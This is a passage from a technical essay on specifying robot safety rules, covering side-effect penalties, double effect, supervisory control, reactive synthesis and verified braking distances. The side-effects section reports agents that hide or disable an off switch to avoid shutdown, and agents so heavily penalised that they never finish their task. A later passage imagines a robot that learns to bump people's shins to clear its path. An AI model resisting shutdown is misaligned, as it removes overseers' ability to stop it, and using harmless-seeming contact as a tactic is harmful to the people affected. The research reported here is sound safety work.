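where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the robot believes that" and $\mathbf{I}$ means "the robot intends to". In words, whenever the robot believes that a person is in its way, it does not intend to advance. In such a program, beliefs and intentions are entries in lists that the program keeps, so a checker can look them up. A technique called model checking explores every course the program could take. With ten yes-or-no beliefs there are 1,024 combinations, which a computer can work through easily. Luckcuck and colleagues list studies that applied this approach to a rescue robot, a satellite and pilotless aircraft, using an agent language called GWENDOLEN and a model checker called AJPF.

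Even if the property is proved, the robot may not stop in time for a person. Its camera may miss her, so that it never believes she is there. It may form that belief too late, or decide to stop and find that its brakes do not respond. A robot with a dead camera satisfies the property, just as it satisfied Baley's amended First Law.

This makes the property a poor replacement for "never strike a person" but a useful part of a controller specification. The engineer can pair it with two assumptions: that the robot believes a person is present no more than a quarter of a second after she comes within 3 metres, and that it stops in time once it no longer intends to advance. If the robot then hits somebody, investigators know that the decision program satisfied the property, provided it ran as verified, and can look for the fault in the camera, the brakes or the assumptions about people.

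### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can list in advance everything that a robot should leave alone. Some researchers therefore train agents with a general penalty for disrupting their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure disruption by how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. Their penalty is

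$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'$ is the state if it had done nothing instead, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ by some sequence of actions and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is then the fraction of states that the action has put out of reach. The agent receives its reward for the task minus $\beta$ times the penalty, where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

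In one test, an agent on a small grid has to move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it back. Pushing the box into the corner puts more states out of reach, so agents trained with this penalty learned to take the longer route.

A still smaller grid shows how the penalty depends on the robot's actions. A dead-end corridor has three squares in a row, with the robot in square 1 and a trolley in square 2. We write this layout as (1, 2). The robot can step in either direction and push the trolley, but it cannot get past it, so only three layouts are possible. The robot pushes the trolley to the end, which gives (2, 3). We can compare a robot that can only push with one that also has a hook, so it can back up and pull the trolley along.

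| Layout | Reachable if the robot waits | Reachable after the push, without a hook | Reachable after the push, with a hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 3) | yes | yes | yes |
| (2, 3) | yes | yes | yes |

Without the hook, the push puts one of the three layouts beyond reach, so the penalty is 1/3. With the hook, the penalty is 0, although the corridor, the trolley and the push are the same. If $\beta$ is 30, the robot without a hook loses 10 points for the push and will look for another way unless pushing gains it more than that. The robot with a hook loses no points for pushing, and the penalty doesn't make it pull the trolley back afterwards. Both robots equally inconvenience anyone who needed the trolley in square 2.

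An extra action can also raise the penalty. If a robot permanently jams a trolley against a cupboard, a robot with an arm is penalized because it can no longer open the cupboard, while a robot without an arm is not, because it never could. The penalty does not account for the people who use the cupboard, whereas the method of Klassen and colleagues counts what other agents can still do.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. The goals can be random, and in their experiments as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. This penalty also depends on the robot's actions, because it is based on how well the robot itself could pursue the goals.

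Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off can pursue more goals than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this. When they measured the agent's effects against what would have happened had it never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch, while those penalised for any change did not. They point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

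Both methods also need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. They note a difficulty with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same difficulty makes the comparison depend on the delivery robot's brakes, since doing nothing means stopping if they lock when the power goes off, but rolling on towards whoever is ahead if they release.

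These penalties are weaker than prohibitions, since a large enough reward outweighs them. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility so that an agent can break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase. The flexibility is appropriate for objects such as eggs and trolleys, but a rule against striking people should still apply when a parcel is urgent.

A heavy penalty can also produce the robot that never moves. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The reward for finishing was therefore $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative, and the agent never finished.

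Recent work on software agents suggests that how passive a penalty makes an agent depends on what the designer penalises. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that is not present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among these "trap" requests from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. In *RLVP* (2026), by contrast, a penalty on specific actions that a program could check cut destructive actions to about a sixth, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. *RLVP* recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action and keeping task success as the main source of reward. Neither study tested robots, but a designer who can name the forbidden action probably has less reason to fear that a penalty will make the robot passive.

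### Double effect

Goals are facts about what a robot is for. Intentions concern why it takes a particular action, and the strongest case for putting them in a rule comes from the doctrine of double effect. This is an old ethical principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out conditions under which such an action is permissible:

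- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would prefer not to be in a situation that calls for the action.

They translated the first four into a formal logic with operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. They left out the fifth because it requires difficult reasoning about situations that did not occur.

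They tested the result on two standard cases in which a runaway tram is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the tram to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of the tram, which stops it and kills that person. Either action saves two people and kills one. To find out whether the death is a means of saving the two, the program removes every statement that mentions the victim from its description and checks whether the two still survive. They survive in the first case because the tram has left their track, but not in the second, because without the victim nothing stops the tram. The program therefore permitted the switch and rejected the push.

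This test uses a description of causes and no information about the agent's internal state, so the tram cases do not show that a rule must name intentions. Another of their examples comes closer to showing this. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. They have the same options and assign the same values to the outcomes, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Under the doctrine, only the first car acted permissibly, even though no record of this one event could distinguish the two.

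A rule against avoidable collisions with dogs could still exclude the second car if it covers every journey. If that car kills dogs whenever it can, it will sooner or later hit one that it could have avoided, and so break the rule. A rule that names the intention would have the advantage of letting an engineer reject the car before that happens, if there is some way to read the intention.

If an agent plans towards an explicit goal, that goal is written in its program, so an engineer can look it up. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that a system which only takes in sensor readings and puts out actions cannot be verified in this way. Asking it to report its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. They therefore require any system under test to reveal at least its intentions and the prohibitions it recognises. They also reject inferring intentions from the values a system assigns to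 outcomes, because an agent may value an outcome highly without intending it. For example, most people would like to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know how unlikely it is.

A learned controller does not normally meet this requirement, because no part of the network is labeled as the robot's intention. The engineer could add an output for the intention, but would then have to show that it matches what actually determines the robot's actions.

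Suppose the delivery robot has learned that people step aside after a gentle bump on the shin. Every bump stays within the force limits, so a rule stated in newtons permits it. Most people would mind this more than an occasional bump from a robot that misjudged a turn, and the doctrine explains this by the robot's use of contact as a means of clearing its path. But an engineer who cannot read the robot's intentions can still write "the robot never touches anyone who has been standing still for three seconds". This rule would prohibit the tactic, and the engineer could check compliance with a ceiling camera. It would also count a misjudged turn as a breach, which is probably worth accepting when the person has not moved.

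## Testing whether a given robot can keep the rule

A ceiling camera can show that a robot broke a rule only after it has happened, but anyone who designs or buys a robot wants to know beforehand whether it can keep the rule. Software engineers and control theorists have each developed an exact test for this. Both tests take the rule and a description of the robot's sensors and actuators as separate inputs, so the rule need not mention the robot.

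### The four-variable model

In *Functional documents for computer systems*, Parnas and Madey (1995) describe a control system with four groups of variables. *Monitored* quantities $m$ are quantities in the world that the user wants the system to measure, and *controlled* quantities $c$ are those the system should influence. The program has no direct contact with either. It reads *inputs* $i$ and writes *outputs* $o$. For the delivery robot, $m$ could be the distance to the nearest person, $i$ the distance that the detector reports, $o$ the braking command and $c$ the robot's actual speed. Each variable stands for a history of values, so a requirement can include delays.

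Five relations connect these variables:

- NAT ("nature"): the combinations of $m$ and $c$ that the physical world allows.
- REQ: the combinations that the customer accepts.
- IN: the inputs that the sensors might deliver for each $m$.
- OUT: the values of $c$ that each output might bring about.
- SOF: the outputs that the software might produce for each input.

IN and OUT allow several results for one cause because real devices are imprecise. A person 3 metres away may register as 2.9 metres or 3.1. The software is acceptable if

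$$\mathrm{NAT} \cap (\mathrm{IN}\cdot\mathrm{SOF}\cdot\mathrm{OUT}) \subseteq \mathrm{REQ},$$

where the dots mean that each relation feeds the next. In words, whatever the sensors, program and actuators can jointly bring about in the physical world must be something that the customer accepts.

REQ refers only to $m$ and $c$, so a world-level rule fits there without change. Giving the robot a new camera changes IN but not REQ. Parnas and Madey admit that a system often cannot measure the exact quantity its user cares about and has to measure a related one. They still advise writing the requirement in terms of the user's quantity, because this usually gives the clearest and simplest document.

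They also check REQ against NAT before considering any equipment. For every physically possible situation, at least one physically possible response must satisfy the requirement. "The robot stops the instant somebody steps out" fails this check because a moving robot with mass cannot stop instantly.

If a device breaks, like the dead camera earlier, IN or OUT no longer describes it, and any software behaviour satisfies the formula. Parnas and Madey propose writing several versions of the relations and requiring the software to satisfy them all. One version might describe a camera that can go blank and pair it with a weaker requirement, such as "the robot comes to rest within five seconds". The engineer then has to decide in advance what a damaged robot must still do.

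Zave and Jackson put much the same content into fewer symbols. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives their form as

$$K, S \vdash R,$$

which is the implication $A \land S \Rightarrow R$ with $K$ in place of $A$ and with $\vdash$ for "together prove". $K$ covers roughly what Parnas and Madey divide among NAT, IN and OUT.

*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) uses van Lamsweerde's example of train doors, which shows how much $K$ must include. The requirement is that the doors stay closed while the train moves. The specification requires the controller to signal "closed" whenever the measured speed is not zero. To show that meeting the specification guarantees the requirement, the engineer needs three more statements: the train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero, the measured speed is zero exactly when the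 real speed is, and the doors are closed exactly when the signal says "closed". If the speedometer reads zero below walking pace, the second statement is false, and the controller could open the doors of a moving train while still meeting its specification.

Van Lamsweerde generally treats such assumptions as demands on the speedometer and the door motor, while Zave and Jackson treat them as descriptions of the environment. The proof is the same either way, but if the assumptions are demands, the speedometer's supplier has to meet one of them, so the engineer knows whom to ask about it.

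In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says $S$ should contain enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Neither his formulation nor the four-variable formula shows whether such an $S$ exists for a given robot.

### When no program will do

*Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2015) addresses whether acceptable software is possible for sensors and actuators that have already been chosen. The US Naval Research Laboratory used the four-variable model from 1978 for the flight software of the A-7 aircraft, and engineers used it in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Ontario. They had no way to check whether such software was possible, so a team could spend years on a program that nobody could write.

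Patcas and colleagues first had to repair the acceptability formula, because a system that never produces any result satisfies it. Such a system has an empty set of behaviours, which is a subset of every set. Under their stricter version, the system must respond in every situation that REQ covers, and every response it might give must be acceptable. If an imprecise device could produce either of two results, the engineer has to assume the worse one.

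Under this version, and provided that REQ is compatible with nature, acceptable software exists exactly when two conditions hold. The sensors must deliver some input in every situation that REQ covers. And for every input $i$ that can arise in those situations, there must be an output $o$, one that the actuators respond to, such that

$$(m,i)\in\mathrm{IN} \ \text{ and } \ (o,c)\in\mathrm{OUT} \ \Rightarrow\ (m,c)\in\mathrm{REQ} \qquad \text{for all } m \text{ and } c.$$

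To apply the second condition, the engineer lists every situation that could have caused a given sensor reading. The robot needs a single command whose every possible effect is acceptable in all of those situations. The commands that pass this test for each reading make up the least restrictive controller specification that keeps the rule. The engineer can therefore, in principle, calculate this specification from the world-level rule and the data sheets, but listing every case is practical only for small systems.

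The main example in the paper is a computer that can shut down a reactor. It must turn the shutdown signal on when the pressure is 2,450 units or more, turn it off at 2,400 or less, and leave it unchanged in between. The device that converts the pressure signal into a number can be wrong by up to 5 units. Suppose the shutdown signal is on and the computer reads 2,400. The true pressure could be anywhere from 2,395 to just under 2,406. The shutdown signal must go off if the pressure is 2,398 but stay on if it is 2,403. The computer has the same inputs in both cases, so no program can satisfy the requirement.

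A better converter would not be enough, because even an ideal one rounds the pressure to whole units and would give the same reading for 2,400.0 and 2,400.5. Patcas and colleagues therefore relax the requirement near its thresholds and use their condition to work out how much tolerance it needs.

The sensor seems to force a change in this rule, but only because the requirement also forbids keeping the reactor shut down needlessly. If the computer only had to shut the reactor down at 2,450 or above, it could allow for the sensor's error by acting a few units early. The rule "Stop whenever a person is within 3 metres, and never otherwise" has the same problem in the corridor, since no camera measures 3 metres exactly. Without "and never otherwise", the robot could keep the rule by stopping slightly early.

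A robot can pass separate tests of its sensors and actuators and still be unable to keep the rule. Suppose somebody is standing by one wall of the corridor, and the rule allows the robot either to stop or to pass along the other wall. The robot's detector reports a person ahead but not which side she is on. At its present speed the robot can swerve but cannot stop in time, so it has to pass her without being able to determine which side is clear.

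Perfect brakes alone would let this robot stop, and a perfect detector alone would let it swerve to the free side. As built, it can do neither safely, because each swerve is wrong in one of the two situations it cannot tell apart. Patcas and colleagues give an abstract counterexample with this structure and conclude that engineers cannot, in general, design the sensor side and the actuator side independently. A rule qualified by "as far as the sensors allow" or "as far as the brakes allow" would also miss this problem, because neither part causes it alone.

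### One guard door and three robots

Control theorists developed a similar test by describing a machine and its surroundings as a sequence of events. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded this approach, *supervisory control*, in the 1980s. A *supervisor* is a controller that monitors events and prevents some of them.

Suppose a factory robot arm works inside a fence with a guard door, under the rule "the arm never moves while the guard door is open". The four relevant events are *open* and *close* for the door, and *start* and *stop* for the arm. At the beginning, the door is shut and the arm is still.

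The University of Waterloo sheet distinguishes actions that the machine controls from those that the environment controls, and actions in which the machine takes part from those in which it does not. Supervisory control draws two similar lines. An event is *controllable* if the supervisor can prevent it and *observable* if the supervisor notices it. Three robots fall on different sides of these lines:

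| Robot | Equipment | Events it can prevent | Events it notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | door sensor, no lock | start, stop | all four |
| B | door sensor and lock | start, stop, open | all four |
| C | lock, no door sensor | start, stop, open | start, stop |

Let $\Sigma_c$ be the set of controllable events and $\Sigma_{uc}$ the set of uncontrollable ones. The supervisor observes a sequence of events $s$ as $P(s)$, which is $s$ with the unobservable events deleted. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) defines a supervisor as a function from what it has observed so far to the set of events it permits next. That set must include every uncontrollable event, because the supervisor cannot forbid them.

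Let $L$ be the set of all sequences that can physically happen and $K$ the set of those that keep the rule. (For a safety rule, any beginning of a sequence in $K$ is also in $K$, which simplifies the formulas.) Ramadge and Wonham's condition is that $K$ is *controllable*:

$$K\Sigma_{uc} \cap L \subseteq K.$$

The expression $K\Sigma_{uc}$ means any sequence in $K$ followed by one uncontrollable event. So if the robot has kept the rule up to now, no uncontrollable event can break it next.

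In 1988 Feng Lin and Wonham published the condition that $K$ is *observable*. For all sequences $s$ and $s'$ in $K$ and every controllable event $\sigma$,

$$P(s)=P(s'),\quad s\sigma\in K,\quad s'\sigma\in L \ \ \Rightarrow\ \ s'\sigma\in K.$$

An observable rule never requires different decisions in situations that the robot's sensors cannot tell apart. If two histories look the same to the robot and the rule allows an event after one of them, it must also allow that event after the other whenever the event can happen there.

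The theorem is that a supervisor can enforce exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is both controllable and observable. "Exactly" means that the supervisor permits every sequence that keeps the rule and no others. Both conditions are necessary because no supervisor can stop an uncontrollable event from breaking the rule, and if two histories look alike to the supervisor but need different decisions, it will get one of them wrong. The conditions are also sufficient. The supervisor can permit a controllable event whenever the rule allows it after some history that matches the supervisor's observations, and observability guarantees that the event won't break the rule after any other matching history.

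*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states that the rule $K$ has to be controllable and observable with respect to the system, its controllable events and the supervisor's observations, so the rule does not have either property by itself. This probably gives the most exact answer available to whether a safety rule depends on the robot, which is that the robot affects whether anyone can enforce the rule but not what the rule means.

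The sequence "start" keeps the rule for robot A because the door is shut. The door can then open, and robot A has no lock to keep it shut. The sequence "start, open" breaks the rule, so the rule is not controllable for robot A.

Robot B locks the door before the arm starts, unlocks it after the arm stops, and does not start the arm while the door is open. It can prevent both events that could break the rule, and it detects everything, so both conditions hold and it can keep the full rule.

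Robot C can also prevent both events, so the rule is controllable. But the rule allows the arm to start before anything has happened and forbids it from starting just after somebody has opened the door. Robot C has detected nothing in either case, so the rule is not observable.

The rule's text is identical for all three robots. A factory with robot A would probably have the sensor cut the arm's power as soon as the door opens. The arm still moves while it brakes, so it briefly breaks the rule. Robot A can keep a different rule, such as "the arm stops within half a second of the door opening", but the fence then has to stand far enough away that nobody can reach the arm in that time.

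### The largest rule a robot can keep

A robot that fails the test may still be able to enforce a stricter rule, called a *sub-rule*, that permits only some of the sequences in $K$. The engineer wants the largest enforceable sub-rule, since it restricts the robot least.

When the robot notices every event, a simple procedure can determine whether it can keep the rule. The guard-door model has four states, because the door can be open or shut and the arm can be moving or still.

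1. Strike out every state that breaks the rule. Here that is "door open, arm moving".
2. Strike out every state from which an event the robot cannot prevent leads to a state already struck out.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more, then have the robot prevent every event that leads from a remaining state to a struck-out one.

For robot A, the second step removes "door shut, arm moving", because the door can open. Both remaining states have the arm still, so the robot has to prevent "start". The largest rule it can enforce is "never start". For robot B, the second step removes nothing, since it can lock the door. (The same backward calculation, applied to positions and speeds instead of four states, gives the safe set of a moving robot.)

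The result is unique because combining controllable sub-rules gives another controllable sub-rule. Suppose a combined rule permits whatever either of two controllable sub-rules permits. Any sequence that keeps the combined rule keeps at least one of the two sub-rules. An uncontrollable event cannot break that sub-rule, so it cannot break the combined rule either. Combining all the controllable sub-rules therefore gives one that contains every other.

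Observable rules do not combine like this. Robot C has two obvious ways to stay safe. It can keep the door, which it knows is shut, locked for good and run the arm freely, or it can leave the door unlocked and never start the arm. Both rules are controllable and observable. The combined rule would permit the arm to start only if nobody has opened the door, but robot C cannot tell whether anybody has.

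Neither option contains the other, and no larger enforceable rule contains both, so robot C has no largest enforceable rule. It also has intermediate options, such as running the arm ten times behind a locked door, then unlocking the door and never starting the arm again. *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) makes the general point that, under partial observation, the union of two solutions need not be a solution.

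The same paper shows that a largest solution does exist when the supervisor can observe every event it can control. Robot C falls outside this case because it can use its lock to keep the door from opening but cannot detect whether the door has opened. Without the lock, the largest enforceable rule would be unique again, but it would be "never start". Robot C is therefore better off with the lock, even though it then has no unique largest rule.

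Theorists have also looked for stricter conditions that always give a unique answer. Lin and Wonham proposed *normality*. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) describes a newer condition, *relative observability*, as weaker than normality and stronger than observability. Relative observability also compares histories that look alike, but some of them come from a wider set of behaviour than the sub-rule permits. For this wider set, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) suggests using the best behaviour a supervisor could achieve if it observed everything.

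For robot C, that wider set is robot B's behavior. Robot B sometimes lets the door open while the arm is still, so the test counts "somebody has opened the door" as a possible history even if robot C has kept the door locked from the start. Robot C therefore fails the test whenever it starts the arm. The unique answer is "never start", and locking the door for good is no longer an option. This answer is safe and easy to compute, but it is a poor result because the arm never does any work.

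The robot's task offers a better way to choose. *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017) states the existence theorem for *nonblocking* supervisors, which never leave the system in a position from which it can no longer complete a task. If completing a task means that the arm has run and stopped, "never start" blocks. Robot A then has no acceptable supervisor. Robot C has one, which keeps the door locked. If the task is instead to let a cleaner in every night, robot C has to leave the arm off. So the goal decides which sub-rule the robot should adopt, although the original rule about the arm and the door does not mention it. (One version of the theorem needs a further technical condition on how the rule treats completed tasks, as *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) notes.)

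### Realizability and its cost

In supervisory control, the goal is to find the most permissive way to keep a rule, while in *reactive synthesis* it is to find any one program that satisfies a formula in temporal logic. The program keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs, and the formula can include liveness as well as safety. A formula is *realizable* if some program satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. Manganaris and colleagues cite work from 2009 that adapted reactive synthesis to robot controllers.

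Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency. The rule "The arm keeps working, and never moves while the door is open" is consistent, since people might leave the door shut. Robot A cannot realize it, because people might keep the door open, and the arm would then have to either stop working or move while the door is open.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, model this as a game between the robot and its environment. In their example, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish without touching coral reefs, and the fish can swim anywhere. The robot's strategy maps the whole history of the game to its next action. Since nobody knows the fish's strategy, the robot's strategy has to succeed against every strategy the fish could follow.

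Whether a robot can keep a rule can depend on the order of moves. Suppose that in each round the door opens or closes first and the arm responds within the same round. Robot A can then keep the guard-door rule and still do some work by holding the arm still whenever the door is open. If the arm has to choose its action first, the door can open during a round in which the arm is already moving. If the door moves first in the model, the arm is assumed to stop instantly. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the players take turns only in the simplified model and may act at the same time in reality. For a heavy arm, it is safer to assume that the arm moves first.

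With that order, the three robots compare as follows when the engineer adds liveness requirements to the rule.

| Robot | Rule alone | Rule, and the arm keeps working | Rule, the arm keeps working, and the door unlocks on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, by never starting | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes, if people always shut the door again |
| C | yes | yes, with the door locked for good | no |

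Robot C fails in the last column even if it has a button for requests and people always shut the door eventually. Once it has unlocked the door, it cannot tell when they have shut it.

Watanabe and colleagues' strategies use the full history, including where the fish have been, so the robot must be able to observe everything. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi solved the more general problem of synthesis with *incomplete information* in the late 1990s. In their version, the formula may refer to inputs that the program cannot read, but the program's outputs may depend only on inputs it can read. The rule can therefore refer to the open door even if robot C has no sensor for it, but robot C must issue the same commands after any two histories that look the same to it.

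A program with incomplete information has to keep track of every possible current state. After unlocking the door, robot C has to allow for both "door shut, arm still" and "door open, arm still", and it may take only actions that are safe in both. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states. The guard door model has 4 states and therefore 15 sets, while a model with 20 states has 1,048,575. If the robot observes everything, a computer can check whether it can keep a safety rule in time roughly proportional to the size of the model, but with incomplete information the time can grow exponentially.

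The worst-case time also depends on the length of the formula. For linear temporal logic, it grows doubly exponentially with the length $n$, roughly as $2^{2^n}$, which is 65,536 for $n = 4$ and more than 4 billion for $n = 5$. Kupferman and Vardi proved that incomplete information does not put the problem in a harder class, but the problem is already doubly exponential with complete information.

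These are worst cases, and engineers avoid many of them by restricting the kinds of formula they use or by modelling only a few discrete decisions. Even a model as small as the guard door's can save a good deal of work. If it shows that no program lets robot C both work and open the door on request, then no amount of training will produce a learned controller that does both, but a switch on the door frame would solve the problem.

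## Calculating safe distances from sensing and braking

The robot's equipment determined a yes-or-no answer for the guard door, but in the corridor it determines how close a moving robot may come to a person and still be sure of stopping first. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) calculated this distance for wheeled robots and proved it correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

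Their model is a loop. The obstacle, which may be a person, picks any direction and any speed up to a known maximum. The robot brakes, stays where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve, which it may do only if a certain distance condition holds. Both then move for a short time, and the loop begins again. The main rule they prove, which they call *passive safety*, is

$$s \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert p - o\rVert > 0,$$

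where $s$ is the robot's speed, $p$ its position and $o$ the nearest point of the obstacle. In words, the robot never touches anything while it is moving. (Somebody may still walk into it once it has stopped.) The rule mentions no sensor, brake or delay, so it is a world-level rule. Those things enter through the distance condition, which belongs to the controller specification.

### Deriving the distance

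Suppose the robot and a person are heading straight for each other. If the robot is moving at $s$ metres per second and its brakes slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, it needs $s/b$ seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is $s/2$, so it travels $s^2/2b$ metres before stopping.

It cannot start braking at once. Let $\varepsilon$ be the longest time between one control decision and the next, including the delays of sensors, computer and brakes. In the worst case the robot has only just begun to accelerate at its maximum rate $A$ when the person turns towards it. Before the next decision it travels $\varepsilon s + A\varepsilon^2/2$, and by then it is moving faster by $A\varepsilon$. Stopping from the higher speed takes a further $A/b$ times the same distance. The delay therefore adds

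$$\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon s\right).$$

The person keeps walking all this time, at a top speed of $V$. The robot takes $\varepsilon + (s + A\varepsilon)/b$ seconds to react and stop, so the person covers

$$V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{s+A\varepsilon}{b}\right) = V\frac{s}{b}+\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\varepsilon V.$$

Adding the three distances gives the condition for passive safety:

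$$\text{distance} > \frac{s^2}{2b}+V\frac{s}{b}+\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(s+V)\right).$$

The robot checks this before it accelerates or takes a new curve, and brakes if the check fails. A robot that is already braking needs only the first two terms. The proof shows that each pass through the loop leaves a moving robot with at least the distance given by those two terms, whatever the obstacle did. The prover took 51,956 steps and about four and a half minutes, and the proof covers curved paths as well as the head-on case.

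Suppose an old and a new delivery robot both move at 1 metre per second and can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. People in the corridor walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The old robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and reacts within 0.2 seconds. The new one brakes at 2 metres per second squared and reacts within 0.1 seconds. The last two columns show the results for the new robot if it knows its position only to within 0.1 metres, or if it knows its position exactly but its brakes work at half strength.

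| Distance in metres | Old robot | New robot | New robot, position error | New robot, half braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot travels before reacting | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.720 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.605 |
| Person walks meanwhile | 2.100 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.800 |
| Allowance for position error | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.04** | **1.38** | **1.48** | **2.51** |

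The person's walking accounts for roughly 70% of the distance for both robots. This is why weak brakes add much more distance than a poor position estimate. A position error of 0.1 metres adds exactly 0.1 metres, but halving the braking adds 1.13 metres, mostly because the person has longer to walk.

Mitsch and colleagues prove separate theorems for these two defects and for an error in the measured speed. In the theorem on weak brakes, the robot may accelerate on good floor and then brake on slippery floor, so the formula reduces $b$ and leaves $A$ unchanged. They also prove a less conservative condition that uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses. Under this condition, the old robot needs 2.50 metres instead of 3.04 if it holds its speed. The theorems have different distance conditions, but they all establish the same rule, that a moving robot touches nobody.

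The dynamic window algorithm, a well-known navigation method from 1997 on which the model is based, allows for braking distance but not reaction time. It would therefore give the old robot 0.5 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle, when the robot needs 0.94 metres.

### From a distance to a speed limit

The same formula gives the speed cap for the cheaper robot, using the figures already assumed for it: $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $b = 0.5$ and $V = 1.4$. A robot at its speed cap does not accelerate, so $A$ is zero, and the distance has to fit inside the camera's range of 3 metres:

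$$s^2 + 2.8\,s + 0.25\,(s+1.4) < 3.$$

This holds up to about 0.70 metres per second. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 0.3, a robot driving at that cap needs 4.6 metres but its sensors reach only 3, so it would have to slow to 0.46 metres per second.

Traffic law has a version of this calculation in the rule of *assured clear distance ahead*. In several American states, drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. The rule refers to the driver's sight and brakes. It works as a specification for driving because it tells drivers how to avoid hitting things, and the reason to obey it is the world-level rule that they should not hit them. It contains no numbers, so the same wording applies to a lorry in fog and a small car in sunshine.

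Read literally, the rule is about stationary obstacles. With $V$ at zero, the cheaper robot could drive at 1.61 metres per second and still stop within 3 metres. That is more than twice its safe speed when a person is walking towards it.

### Four properties

Passive safety is one of four rules that Mitsch and colleagues prove. The table gives the distance each rule requires for each of the two robots at 1 metre per second. The distances for *passive friendly* safety are calculated assuming that a person takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second.

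| Rule | What the robot must ensure | Assumption about obstacles | Old robot (m) | New robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches a stationary obstacle | They never move | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Passive | It touches nothing while moving | Top speed | 3.04 | 1.38 |
| Passive friendly | While moving, it leaves others enough room to stop | Top speed, reaction time, braking | 4.35 | 2.70 |
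| Passive orientation | It touches nothing while moving, except some obstacles that were out of sight | Top speed | 3.04 | 1.38 |

The friendly version exists because a robot can satisfy passive safety in unhelpful ways. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, give the example of a robot that moves quickly to a stop right in front of a train. In the corridor, it might halt at the feet of somebody who is running for the lift. If $b_o$ is the obstacle's braking and $\tau$ its reaction time, passive friendly safety requires

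$$s \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert p-o\rVert > \frac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V.$$

An extra part of the proof shows that an obstacle with that much room can stop without swerving. The new quantities describe the person's abilities, not the robot's, so this is still a world-level rule.

*Passive orientation* safety is different. Its formula is

$$s \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert p-o\rVert > 0 \;\lor\; (\mathit{Visible} \le 0 \,\land\, |\beta| < \gamma).$$

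$\mathit{Visible}$ is positive if the robot's sensors could see the obstacle when the robot chose its present curve. $\gamma$ is the angular width of the robot's field of view, and $\beta$ is the angle through which it has turned since choosing the curve. A collision therefore does not violate the rule if the obstacle was out of sight when the robot chose its curve and the robot has not turned beyond what it could see. The sensor appears in the safety property as well as in the controller's conditions.

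The controller needs a second condition to go with this property, which the paper calls *clear distance ahead*. On a curve of radius $r$, the robot must be able to stop before it has turned out of the area it could see:

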